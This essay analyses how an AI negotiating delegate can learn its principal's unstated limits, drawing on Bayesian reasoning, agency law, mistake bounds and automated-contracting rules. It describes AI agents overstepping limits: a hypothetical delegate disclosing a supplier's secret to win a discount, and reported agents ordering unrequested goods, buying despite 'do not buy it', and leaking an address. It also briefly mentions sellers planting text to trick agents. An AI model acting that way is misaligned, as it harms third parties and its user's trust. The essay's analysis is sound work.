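If she reads everything, the delegate multiplies 0.0678 by 0.2, which gives 0.0136, and 0.9322 by 0.9, which gives 0.8390. The updated probability is 0.0136 / (0.0136 + 0.8390), or 0.016. If she reads one transcript in ten, the two products are 0.0624 and 0.9229, and the probability is 0.063, barely lower than the earlier 0.0678. The delegate would need about twenty such silences to learn as much as from one deal it knew she had read about.

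The delegate may not know how often Mara reads, which makes long silences uninformative about her limits. Suppose it gives even odds to her reading everything and her reading nothing. The first silence lowers the probability that hard bargaining is always barred from 0.068 to 0.044, and a second lowers it to 0.040. The probability then rises to 0.051 after ten silent deals and 0.065 after thirty. If Mara were reading everything, she would occasionally complain even about permitted bargaining, so a longer silence makes it more likely that she isn't reading at all.

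Even if Mara did read about the wholesaler, her silence would be no reason to press Tomas again. She may want to protect only Tomas, or only the small suppliers she knows. In either case she would accept hard bargaining with a wholesaler she has never met, so her silence is equally likely under both explanations and doesn't change the odds between them.

Mara is also more likely to look into a deal that went wrong. Suppose she reads the transcripts of half the deals that turn out badly and one in twenty of those that turn out well. A violation then has a 40% chance of drawing an objection in a bad deal and a 4% chance in a good one. Most of her objections to violations will concern bad deals unless the delegate commits at least ten times as many violations in good deals. The delegate could easily conclude that she cares about losing money when she cares about how it treats people.

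The delegate can make the principal's silence more informative by telling her plainly what it did. If she reads "I pushed the wholesaler hard and he was annoyed" and doesn't object, the delegate learns something about her limits. It learns almost nothing about them if she doesn't object to "Saved 12% on clay", because she can't object to conduct she hasn't heard about. The reading rate in the calculation is the chance that she learns of the act, which may be much lower than the chance that she opens the message.

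### When the law treats silence as permission

Courts have had to decide what a principal's silence means in many disputes over whether an agent had permission to act. US courts often consult the Restatements of Agency, in which the American Law Institute sets out the principles of agency law. Under section 43 of the first two Restatements, if a principal acquiesces in an act that the agent's instructions might reasonably have covered, that indicates that they did cover it. If the instructions clearly didn't cover the act, acquiescence indicates only that the principal accepts it after the fact. Acquiescence in a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank*, a 1987 Iowa case, repeats the rule about a series in almost the same words.

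The Arkansas Supreme Court explained how much this rule requires in *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937). An insurance agent named Holman had told a wholesale company that it was immediately covered against theft by a newly hired collector. Within about a week, the collector disappeared with several hundred dollars and the company's car. Holman had no written authority to promise this cover, but said he had been doing so for ten years and nobody had ever told him to stop.

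The court accepted the rule in section 43 but decided that it didn't help Holman's customer. A principal can't acquiesce in something without knowing about it, and there was no good evidence that the insurer's general agent had known. The court found that Holman had told the general agent about such a promise only once, after the theft, and that promise involved a different insurer. It added that one occasion was far from a "series of acts". In terms of the calculation above, ten years of silence provided almost no evidence of acquiescence because the chance that anyone had read the transcripts was close to zero.

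*Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) puts more emphasis on the agent's own understanding. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. DeMott's *Ratification* quotes an official comment that whether this belief is reasonable depends partly on whether the principal knew the agent had done similar things before and let them pass. Silence still counts only if the principal knew, but it now helps determine what the agent could reasonably believe. The principal also cannot withdraw permission retroactively because a deal went badly. Once Mara has objected, though, the delegate can no longer reasonably believe that she would approve of the same thing next time.

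Neither version of the rule specifies how similar a later act must be to earlier ones. In the Arkansas Court of Appeals' *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc* (1995), a restaurant company's employee had regularly charged small printing jobs to its account, then charged $23,000 worth of programs for a music festival. The chief executive noticed the charge the night before the festival and "didn't give it a second thought". He objected roughly ten days after the festival, which had been a financial failure.

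The court made the company pay, upholding a finding that the employee had acted within his authority, and cited section 43 among the relevant principles. One judge agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. The employee's earlier charges had averaged about $20, none had exceeded $75, and all had been for the restaurant, so the judge thought they gave him no authority to place a $23,000 festival order. He would have held the company liable because it had kept the programs and sold them after learning of the charge. His narrower reading of the earlier charges is safer for a delegate. If Mara has let it haggle over a few delivery fees, that doesn't mean she has approved of it threatening to take all her business elsewhere.

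Courts also hold silence against a principal to protect third parties who relied on appearances, a reason that doesn't apply to the delegate. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* (2013), an oil company let a contractor negotiate a lease in its name and denied that he had authority only after the price of oil collapsed. A Texas appeals court described the company as "regretting the outcome of the agent's actions" and held it to the lease because the landowner had relied on appearances that the company had created and had done nothing to correct.

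DeMott describes the law in this area as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and treating outsiders fairly. Tomas might deserve to keep the benefit of a deal that Mara allowed him to rely on. But the delegate is deciding how to behave in the next negotiation, and nobody has yet relied on its choice. It should therefore demand better evidence of Mara's consent than a court would need to hold her to a deal. The third Restatement sets a similarly high standard for conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. The principal's consent excuses it only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, or the principal has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't want to know them.

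## How many violations it takes to learn a limit

Because silence is such weak evidence, Mara's delegate has to learn most of her limits by crossing them. Learning theory offers a way to count these violations, called a mistake bound. It is a ceiling on the number of errors a learner can make while working out a rule, regardless of which cases it meets or in what order.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives a short proof of one such bound. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. In each new case, it follows the majority of the rules on the list, then learns the correct answer and deletes every rule that got it wrong. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the rules were wrong and are deleted. The true rule always survives, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N errors. That is at most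 nine errors for a thousand candidates and 19 for a million.

This method is the halving algorithm. Four limits could explain Mara's message about Tomas, so the delegate will make at most two more errors. Suppose it next bargains hard with another small supplier Mara knows, without using anything told in confidence. The limits that protect such suppliers or everybody forbid this, while the one that protects only Tomas and the one on confidences allow it. If Mara objects, the delegate still has to find out whether she would also protect strangers, which takes at most one more error.

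The bound does not specify when the errors will occur. Littlestone points out that a learner may see the same case many times before it encounters one it hasn't learned to answer.

### Caution that nobody corrects

Littlestone's proof assumes that the learner finds out after every case whether it was right, but Mara's delegate finds out only when it acts. Suppose it is about to negotiate Tomas's next delivery and has no secrets to use. Three of the four limits on its list forbid pressing him hard, so the delegate follows the majority and holds back. If Mara minded only the broken confidence, this is an error, and she pays more than she had to. But she is unlikely to write "You should have pressed him harder", because she can't know that he would have given in. All four limits therefore stay on the list, and the delegate repeats the error with every delivery.

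*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies this one-sided feedback. A learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For the delegate, tasting means acting, a rotten apple is an act that crosses one of Mara's limits, and discarding a good apple is needless caution. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to spam filtering, where people often never check the messages the filter has hidden.

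A delegate could avoid violations by acting only when every rule on its list allows the act. But it would learn nothing, because an act that every rule allows can't show that any of them is wrong. It could instead act whenever at least one rule allows it. It would then never be needlessly cautious, and each violation would remove at least one rule from the list. But with a thousand rules it might commit 999 violations, whereas the halving algorithm, with full feedback, would make at most nine errors.

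Long and colleagues showed how to convert a learner that works with full feedback into one that works with one-sided feedback. If the original learner commits at most M₊ violations and M₋ needless refusals, the converted one makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) errors on average over T cases. The converted learner acts with a small probability p when the original would hold back. It takes about 1/p repetitions to discover each needless refusal, or M₋/p in all, and it makes at most about pT of these trial acts. The sum of these two terms is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which makes each equal to √(T·M₋).

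Over 400 deals with M₋ = 1, p would be one in twenty. The delegate might then commit twenty violations just to check whether it was being too careful. Mara would have good reason to object to the policy itself, since each time the delegate would be doing something it had concluded she probably forbids.

### How errors grow with the number of deals

Raman and colleagues worked out how the worst-case number of errors grows with the number of cases, T, assuming one candidate rule fits perfectly. With full feedback, the number of errors either stays below a fixed ceiling or grows in proportion to T. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √T.

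How fast the errors grow depends on a number called the effective width, W. A learner with full feedback that must keep its violations below some fixed ceiling has to be allowed at least W − 1 needless refusals. If W is 1, the learner never needs to refuse without cause, so one-sided feedback hides nothing important and the errors eventually stop. If W is larger but finite, the errors grow as √((W − 1)T), because the learner has to keep checking for refusals that nobody will correct. If W is infinite, they grow in proportion to T.

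Suppose Mara forbids exactly one tactic out of an endless list. The delegate can use any tactic until she objects, and it then knows the whole rule after a single violation. Now suppose she permits exactly one tactic. A learner with full feedback would again need only one error, since it could refuse everything until told it had refused the permitted tactic. The delegate is never told this, so it must either try tactics that are almost all forbidden or risk passing up the permitted one indefinitely. Raman and colleagues' upper bound for this case is 1 + 2√T errors on average over T deals. That is 41 errors over 400 deals and about ten over 20, a weak guarantee for a potter who buys clay every few weeks.

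If no candidate rule fits Mara perfectly, the natural measure is how many more errors the delegate makes than the best rule on its list. Raman and colleagues show that, over T deals, this excess is at least √(LT/8) and at most 3√(LT ln T) in the worst case. L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of errors that a hard enough sequence of cases can force on any deterministic learner with full feedback. With L = 1 and 400 deals, the bounds are about 7 and 147, which is a wide range.

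Nearly all the earlier methods relied on chance to decide when to take a risk. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that when one candidate fits perfectly, any set of rules learnable with chance is also learnable without it. The upper bound for learning without chance has an extra factor of √(log T), which is about 2.4 for 400 deals and 3 for 10,000, ignoring constants. A principal might well accept that increase for a delegate whose risks she could predict, although a deterministic learner also has to try things that may turn out to be violations.

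### Fifteen degrees of pressure

Suppose the delegate can apply 15 levels of pressure to a supplier, from a polite question about the price to a threat to take all of Mara's business elsewhere. Mara accepts every level up to some cutoff and none above it. The cutoff could be any whole number from 0 (no pressure is acceptable) to 15 (every level is acceptable), so there are 16 candidate rules. Assume for now that Mara sees every deal and objects exactly when the delegate exceeds the cutoff.

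The delegate can find the cutoff in four deals by bisecting. It starts at degree 8, then tries 4 if Mara objects or 12 if she doesn't, and keeps halving the remaining range. If she accepts no pressure, the delegate tries 8, 4, 2 and 1, and all four are violations. Alternatively, it can start at degree 1 and climb one degree per deal until she objects. It then commits at most one violation but may need 15 deals. If the cutoff is 15, the delegate applies less pressure than Mara would accept in the first 14 of those deals.

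A well-known puzzle about dropping eggs from a building has the same structure, and its solution gives the options in between. *Egg Drop Problems* (Cao, Chen and Miller, 2025) describes the usual version, in which someone has two eggs and wants to know from which of 36 floors an egg would survive a fall. An unbroken egg can be dropped again, and eight drops are always enough. In Mara's case, each deal is a drop, and each violation is a broken egg. The paper also quotes Boardman's formula for the number of floors that k eggs and n drops can cover, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, j) for j from 1 to k.

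With two violations allowed, five deals cover 5 + 10 = 15 degrees. The delegate tries degrees 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 in turn until Mara objects, then tries the degrees between the last one she accepted and the one she objected to, starting with the lowest. If she objects at 9, for example, it tries 6, 7 and 8. Allowing a second violation therefore reduces the maximum from 15 deals to five. Allowing a third doesn't reduce it further, and allowing a fourth reduces it to four. On a scale of 100 degrees, a second violation would reduce the maximum from 100 deals to 14.

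Every timid deal counts equally toward these maximums. The table also shows the averages if all 16 cutoffs are equally likely. The shortfall is the total number of degrees by which the delegate stayed below the cutoff across all its deals.

| Method | Most deals | Most violations | Average violations | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisecting | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Jumping, then climbing | 5 | 2 | 1.56 | 6.13 |
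| Climbing from degree 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.94 | 35.00 |

The best method depends on how bad a violation is compared with a timid deal. The bounds on apple tasting don't reflect this difference because they count each as one error. If each degree of shortfall costs Mara $1, bisecting is the cheapest of the three methods on average when a violation costs less than about $8. Jumping and then climbing is cheapest between about $8 and $46, and climbing from the bottom is cheapest above that. If no sum would make up for a violation, none of the three is acceptable, because even the climbing delegate usually stops only after committing one.

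Sellers have a similar problem when they don't know how much a buyer will pay. A price slightly too low costs them a little, and a price slightly too high loses the sale. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) analyses a method by Kleinberg and Leighton that raises the price in small steps and makes the steps much smaller after each refusal. If the first steps are a quarter of the price range, the next sizes are 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. The number of refusals therefore grows only with log log T, where T is the number of offers, and this seller would get at most five refusals in a million offers. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) applies the same search to a market where a trade fails only if all the buyers reject the price.

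The method suits sellers because a refusal loses them at most one sale, but a violation can easily cost Mara more than the deal was worth.

Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, do allow different losses for the two kinds of error. They study Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one explanation at random, according to the current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. The learner's expected excess loss grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features it considers. This is close to the best possible growth in T. Such a draw would be reckless for Mara's delegate. After her bare complaint, the explanations under which she doesn't mind the pressure had a combined probability of 0.39, so the delegate would have a 39% chance of pressing Tomas just as hard the next time. Assigning a larger loss to violations wouldn't lower that chance, because the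 delegate acts as if the explanation it has drawn were certain.

### What structure saves

Climbing needs so few violations because one objection rules out many degrees at once. If Mara objects to degree 6, the delegate knows not to try degrees 7 to 15. Suppose it had 15 unrelated tactics instead, any of which she might allow or forbid. There would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, and the halving bound would be 15 errors. A delegate that tried every tactic would commit a violation for each one she forbids. Raman and colleagues showed that the worst case for n unrelated limits is between n/8 and n errors, so the worst-case number of errors grows with n whatever method the delegate uses.

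Most people's limits are probably somewhere in between. A deal might have a thousand features that could matter to Mara, from the supplier's age to the day of the week, but she cares about two at most. If she objects whenever either is present, there are 500,501 candidate rules, and the halving bound is 18 errors rather than 1,000. Littlestone's main result is an algorithm that learns such rules without storing the whole list. Its errors grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. That result assumes full feedback, but Long and colleagues found nearly optimal apple-tasting methods for the same kind of rule.

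An ordered scale also helps because the delegate chooses how hard to press, whereas in Raman and colleagues' model an adversary chooses the cases. If pressure varied continuously, the adversary could always pick a degree between the highest Mara was known to accept and the lowest she was known to forbid, making the delegate wrong about half the time forever, even with full feedback.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner see all n cases at the start and choose the order in which to answer them. They find that when some candidate rule fits every case, the worst-case number of errors either stays below a fixed ceiling, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

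One of Devale and colleagues' bounds multiplies two measures of how complicated the set of possible rules is. The star number is the size of the largest group of cases for which some possible rule forbids them all and, for each case, another permits it and forbids the rest. The self-directed dimension is the number of errors the learner would need if it could choose the order of the cases and had full feedback. Both are 1 for a cutoff on a single scale, however finely divided, so the learner makes at most one error. It does this by working up the scale, as Mara's delegate did. But each case in the paper is a fixed act to accept or refuse, so a gentle act that succeeds counts as correct, whereas Mara's delegate loses money whenever it could have pressed harder in the same deal.

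Choosing the order doesn't help much if Mara permits only one tactic out of an endless list. The star number is then infinite, and the errors still grow roughly as √n. Here, Devale and colleagues' method sets aside any rule that would permit only a few of the remaining acts, since the delegate would lose little by refusing those acts even if the rule were true. It then tries the act that the largest share of the other rules permits, so the safest acts come first and each violation eliminates a fair share of those rules.

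Assuming a structure reduces the number of violations needed only if the principal's limits really have that structure. Mara may accept a blunt threat to buy elsewhere but hate a false compliment. Then no single cutoff on a scale from mild to harsh separates the tactics she accepts from the ones she doesn't. A delegate that assumed such a cutoff would wrongly rule out the threat after she objected to the compliment.

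A learner can sometimes detect this kind of mistake. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people correct robots by indicating only a direction, such as "left". Each correction rules out some of the safety limits the robot considers possible. They prove that the robot either learns an acceptable limit within a fixed number of corrections or establishes that none of its candidates fits. A few tens of corrections were enough in two simulated games and a water-pouring task with a real robot arm. But people usually made these corrections while the robot was still moving safely, and Xie and colleagues remark that correcting a vehicle after it has crashed is futile. Mara objects only after a limit has been violated, so the same number of corrections from her would mean tens of violations.

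### Missed objections and moving limits

The guarantee of at most one violation also depends on Mara noticing the violation. Suppose she reads one transcript in ten and objects to 80% of the violations she reads about, and that her cutoff is degree 5. A delegate that moves up one degree each time she doesn't object has a 43% chance of committing ten violations, at degrees 6 through 15, without hearing from her.

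Mara's cutoff may also move. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) studies learners whose target changes gradually, and judges them by how much movement they can tolerate between examples. With one-sided feedback, the direction of movement also matters. If Mara becomes stricter, the delegate will find out when it commits another violation and she objects, but if she becomes more relaxed, it will go on holding back and nothing will prompt her to correct it.

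## Which violations can be undone

Mistake bounds count every violation as one error, but some violations are much easier to undo than others. If the delegate orders the wrong clay, Mara can probably return it for little more than the postage. But nobody can make Tomas forget what he heard about Ines.

One act can do several kinds of harm, and each may need a different repair, so it makes more sense to sort the harms than the acts.

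| Harm | What may repair it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted purchase | Cancellation or refund | Postage and the seller's wasted work |
| Unfair or unsuitable terms | Renegotiation, if the counterpart agrees | Plans that somebody has already made around the deal |
| An insulted friend | Apology, if the friend accepts it | Wariness |
| A missed deadline | An extension, if whoever set the deadline allows one | A lost opportunity, which money may partly cover |
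| A broken confidence | Apology, at best | Less trust in future |
| A disclosed secret | Nothing | Whatever people do with what they know |

When the delegate told Tomas about Ines, it both broke a confidence and disclosed a secret. Ines might forgive the broken confidence, but Mara can only ask Tomas to keep the secret.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes two real mishaps, one easier to undo than the other. An investor's agent added 72 eggs to his grocery order, though eggs weren't on his list. A refund would mostly fix that. In the other, a man said that Meta's agent had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his door. He can refuse to sell them anything, but they still know where he lives.

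Missed deadlines are harder to classify because someone else decides whether they can be undone. If the delegate misses the application deadline for a craft fair, the organizers may let Mara in anyway, or they may have given her stall to another potter.

Time also limits which violations can be undone. Mara can return the clay only until she uses it. If Tomas lays off an assistant because he expects to lose Ines's orders, paying Tomas the old price will no longer put him back where he was. A violation that Mara could have undone on Monday may be permanent by the time she reads the transcript on Friday.

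A refund often leaves the relationship damaged because the deal also changed how the other person sees the principal. Tomas now believes, rightly or not, that Mara will have a friend pressured when she stands to gain money. Returning the discount is some evidence against that, but he may wonder whether she is only embarrassed at being found out. An apology can help if it tells him something he didn't know, such as that Mara had no idea what the delegate was doing and has since told it to stop. It would probably mean more coming from her than from the delegate, which can produce apologies without effort.

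### When an objection releases the principal

Mara usually can't get out of a contract just because she regrets it. Under the third Restatement of Agency, an agent can bind a principal through actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. An agent can also bind a principal through apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

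Suppose Mara employs a human buyer and introduces him to a wholesaler as the person who handles her orders. She privately tells him to spend no more than $500, and he orders $800 of clay. He had no actual authority to spend that much, but the wholesaler couldn't have known about the limit, so Mara owes the $800. She may be able to recover her loss from the buyer, since he disobeyed her.

If the buyer had neither kind of authority, Mara could refuse the deal or ratify it, which means accepting it after the fact as if she had authorized it from the start. Ratification binds her only if she knew the material facts. She must ratify the whole deal or none of it, and she can't ratify it once the wholesaler has withdrawn. She can also ratify through her conduct. If she complains about the order and then uses the clay, a court may well hold her to it, much as one judge in the *Hot Stuff* case would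 have held the restaurant company to the festival programs it had sold.

Under agency law, an objection releases the principal from a deal only if the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make it and she hasn't ratified it. Mara's message about Tomas doesn't release her. She had asked the delegate to bargain with him, so it was entitled to make the contract, even though it crossed her limits on how to bargain.

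Mara doesn't need to be released anyway. She wants to give the discount back, and nothing in the contract stops her from paying Tomas more. If the delegate took her objection as an instruction to cancel, Tomas would lose the sale as well.

### Whether software can have authority

Lawyers developed these rules for people and companies, and they disagree about whether the rules apply to software. An official comment in the third Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) likewise compares a company's chatbot to a vending machine or a parking meter. In the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, also describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

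A delegate told to "get a good price from suppliers" has to work out what Mara would want, as the law of actual authority expects of a human agent. Simple tools such as parking meters aren't given instructions that open. If the delegate is still only a tool, it has no authority to exceed. Mara is then bound by its deals, and any dispute over instructions it ignored is between her and the company that supplied it.

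The two approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to McDermott Will & Emery, a chatbot's promises bind a company if customers reasonably understand that the company has authorized it to make them. That is very close to the test for apparent authority. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes a debate over model rules that also treat consumers' digital assistants as tools. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules departed from agency theory, given their agent-like features.

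The biggest difference is who pays afterwards. A human buyer who disobeys Mara may have to compensate her for the loss. If he had no authority at all, he may owe the wholesaler too, because dealing in Mara's name implied that he had it. Software has no money and nobody can sue it. A brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues that the companies that train and deploy agents should be fiduciaries, owing users a duty of loyalty. This would give Mara a company to hold responsible, at least when the delegate's conflicting interests caused the problem. It would help her less if the delegate honestly misread her wishes.

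### Rules for automated contracts

UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this attribution.

Under an exception in Article 8, the counterpart can't rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterpart knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a wholesaler has sold Mara 40 kilograms of clay a month for two years, and her delegate suddenly orders 4,000. She could hardly have expected that, and the wholesaler ought to have realized something was wrong, so he couldn't hold her to the order. If the delegate had ordered 60 kilograms, she would probably have to pay.

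Tomas had no reason to think that Mara would be surprised by a hard bargain, so article 8 wouldn't affect their contract. The outcome is less clear if the delegate repeats a violation. Mara could argue that she didn't expect the act because she had already objected to it, but the counterpart could reply that she knew the delegate was capable of it. A model law also has no force until a state enacts it, and UNCITRAL leaves each state to decide whether to include article 8.

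Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, is narrower. It allows an individual to undo her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a store's ordering system, if that system provided no way to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. This works for a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it fits Mara poorly because her own delegate made the mistake and the other side may not be using an electronic agent. Her remaining option is the general law of mistake.

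The EU's right of withdrawal avoids most of these questions. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys goods online from a business can usually withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she doesn't have to prove what she told her agent. She generally pays the return postage. The right doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, goods made to the buyer's specifications, or hotel bookings for particular dates. It would apply to an unwanted shirt but not to 72 eggs. It wouldn't apply to Mara's clay either, because she buys it for her business.

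The European Law Institute's model rules, published in 2025, would give consumers more protection when an assistant misbehaves. Under article 22, an assistant's action wouldn't fully count as the consumer's own if it departed from reasonable expectations. Article 6 would require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out altogether. An objection that stops a purchase is worth much more than one like Mara's, which came after the deal. The rules are still proposals, and a European Commission official at the institute's discussion warned that some of them might go too far and discourage innovation.

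Businesses can write their own rules into a contract without waiting for legislators. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The draft distinguishes actions that are merely "unwanted" from those that are "unexpected", and only an unexpected action can release the user. The parties can define "unexpected" as anything outside the purposes stated in their contract, anything they could not reasonably have expected, or anything that departs from the settings the user gave the system.

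The parties also choose what an objection does. In one version, the user can ask to be released, and the two sides review the action together. In another, she is bound unless she gives prompt notice. A third lets her accept an unexpected deal that she likes, which amounts to ratification.

If Mara and Tomas had agreed to such terms, and Mara had set the delegate never to use confidences, she might have been able to cancel the deal. But that would have required her to state the limit beforehand, which she hadn't done. The terms also affect only the two parties to the contract, so they wouldn't help Ines.

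### An order that nobody approved

Even when a principal has stated a limit, she may have trouble proving that the agent crossed it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and adds, "do not buy it". The agent orders one anyway. When the shopper disputes the charge, the retailer's records show an order from her account, the AI company's show her instruction, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

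This can happen because the shopper may have given the agent access to her account weeks earlier. Many websites use OAuth, which gives an application a digital token that it can present instead of a password. If the token permits checkout, the retailer sees valid permission to buy and never receives the instruction "do not buy it", which stays within the AI company's system.

As of November 2026, a shopper could easily end up paying for a purchase her AI got wrong. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, explains that once a customer has authorized an AI to act, banks treat its purchases as her responsibility, as if she had lent someone her card. Kiplinger found that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

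The type of card matters too, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Under US law, a credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The debit card rules mostly concern bank errors and transfers that the customer didn't authorize. They generally don't protect her from someone she gave access to, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unsettled how this applies when she gave access to software.

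Google's Agent Payments Protocol is an attempt to supply the missing evidence. Wagman (2026) explains in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved. In Google's original design, one kind of mandate holds the shopper's conditions and another holds the exact items and price. With a signed record of the shirt instruction, the shopper could show that she had approved only a search.

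Wagman points out that a signature can't prove the agent understood what the user wanted. In her example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is authorized and each merchant delivers what the agent ordered, so it isn't clear who should bear the loss. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, reduces this risk by having users approve every purchase, though Wagman expects that step to disappear.

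Mandates would help even less with Mara's problem. Wagman notes that agents' permissions still mostly concern prices, timing and products. A complete record of the Tomas deal would show that Mara authorized a negotiation and that the delegate got her a good price, but it couldn't include a limit she had never expressed.

### The proposed AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would regulate some of these agents, though its main purpose is to make large online platforms open their services to agents that users choose. The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would also forbid an agent to act against its user's "directions or reasonable expectations" and require it to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user could see. Neither a contract nor the user's consent could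 waive these duties.

The reference to reasonable expectations matters to someone like Mara because it could cover limits she never wrote down. But the draft's ban on foreseeable harm protects only the user. Ines and Tomas would have to rely on other law or argue that Mara reasonably expected her delegate to treat them decently.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for proving delegation and recording what agents do. But as Fortune's article observes, the bill doesn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final charge. The shirt dispute could therefore arise even if everyone complied.

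Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Warner or someone else will have to introduce it again.

### The seller who relied on the deal

Letting principals cancel whatever they object to could be unfair to the people their delegates dealt with. The seller of the shirt packed and shipped it in good faith. A supplier might have turned away another customer, or bought materials for an order that Mara's delegate placed. Apparent authority exists largely to protect these people, who can see that someone has sent an agent but not what the agent's instructions were. Tang raised the same concern about the European Law Institute's consumer rules,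 which she thought might be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably.

Easy cancellation could also make delegates more reckless. Take the 15 degrees of pressure again, with each degree of shortfall costing Mara $1, and suppose that every violation leads to a cancelled order that wastes $20 of shipping and work. If Mara bears all of that, her delegate does best by jumping and then climbing, which takes 1.56 violations on average. If she can pass $15 of it on to the seller, each violation costs her only $5. Bisecting is then cheaper for her, but it takes two violations on average. The average waste rises from about $31 to $40, and sellers pay $30 of it so that the delegate can learn Mara's limits, even though they may never deal with her again.

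Several rules limit this by requiring the principal to object quickly and return what she received. A short deadline also stops her from waiting to see whether the price of clay falls before deciding whether the delegate overstepped. EU rules let more of the cost fall on sellers, perhaps because a business that handles many orders can include returns in its prices. A small supplier like Tomas would find that much harder.

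The loss could also fall on the AI provider, instead of the principal or the seller. At the conference PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That would often be the provider when an agent ignores a clear instruction such as "do not buy it", but less obviously so when the principal never stated the limit. Only Mara, for example, could have told the delegate how she felt about Tomas.

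Davis Wright Tremaine warns that some sellers may plant text that tricks an agent into buying things or revealing its user's private information. A seller who did this would have no honest reliance to protect, so Mara should be able to cancel the purchase. But cancelling wouldn't take back any private information the agent had already revealed.

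## When the delegate should ask before acting

Mara's delegate could have spared Ines by asking Mara one question before it spoke to Tomas: "May I tell him that Ines is leaving?" Asking first can prevent harm that nobody can undo. But if the delegate asked about everything, Mara might as well negotiate for herself, so it has to decide which questions are worth her time.

Suppose the delegate assigns probability p to an act crossing one of Mara's limits. Compared with the delegate holding back, the act leaves her worse off by L if it crosses a limit and better off by G if it doesn't. Answering a question makes her worse off by c, in time and irritation. Assume for now that her answer is correct and arrives in time.

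Suppose an action has probability p of violating one of Mara's limits, with a loss of L if it does and a gain of G if it doesn't. Acting without asking is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. If the delegate asks first, it acts only when Mara permits it, which is worth (1 − p)G − c on average, where c is the loss from asking. Asking is therefore better whenever pL is greater than c.

If asking costs $2 and a violation would cost $20, the delegate should ask when the probability of a violation is above 0.10. If a violation would cost $1,000, the threshold is 0.002. After Mara's complaint about Tomas, the probability that she objects to hard bargaining with anybody was 0.068, so the delegate could press an unfamiliar wholesaler without asking if a violation would cost her $20, but not if it would cost her $1,000. After she read about one such negotiation and said nothing, the probability fell to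 0.016, which is still eight times the lower threshold.

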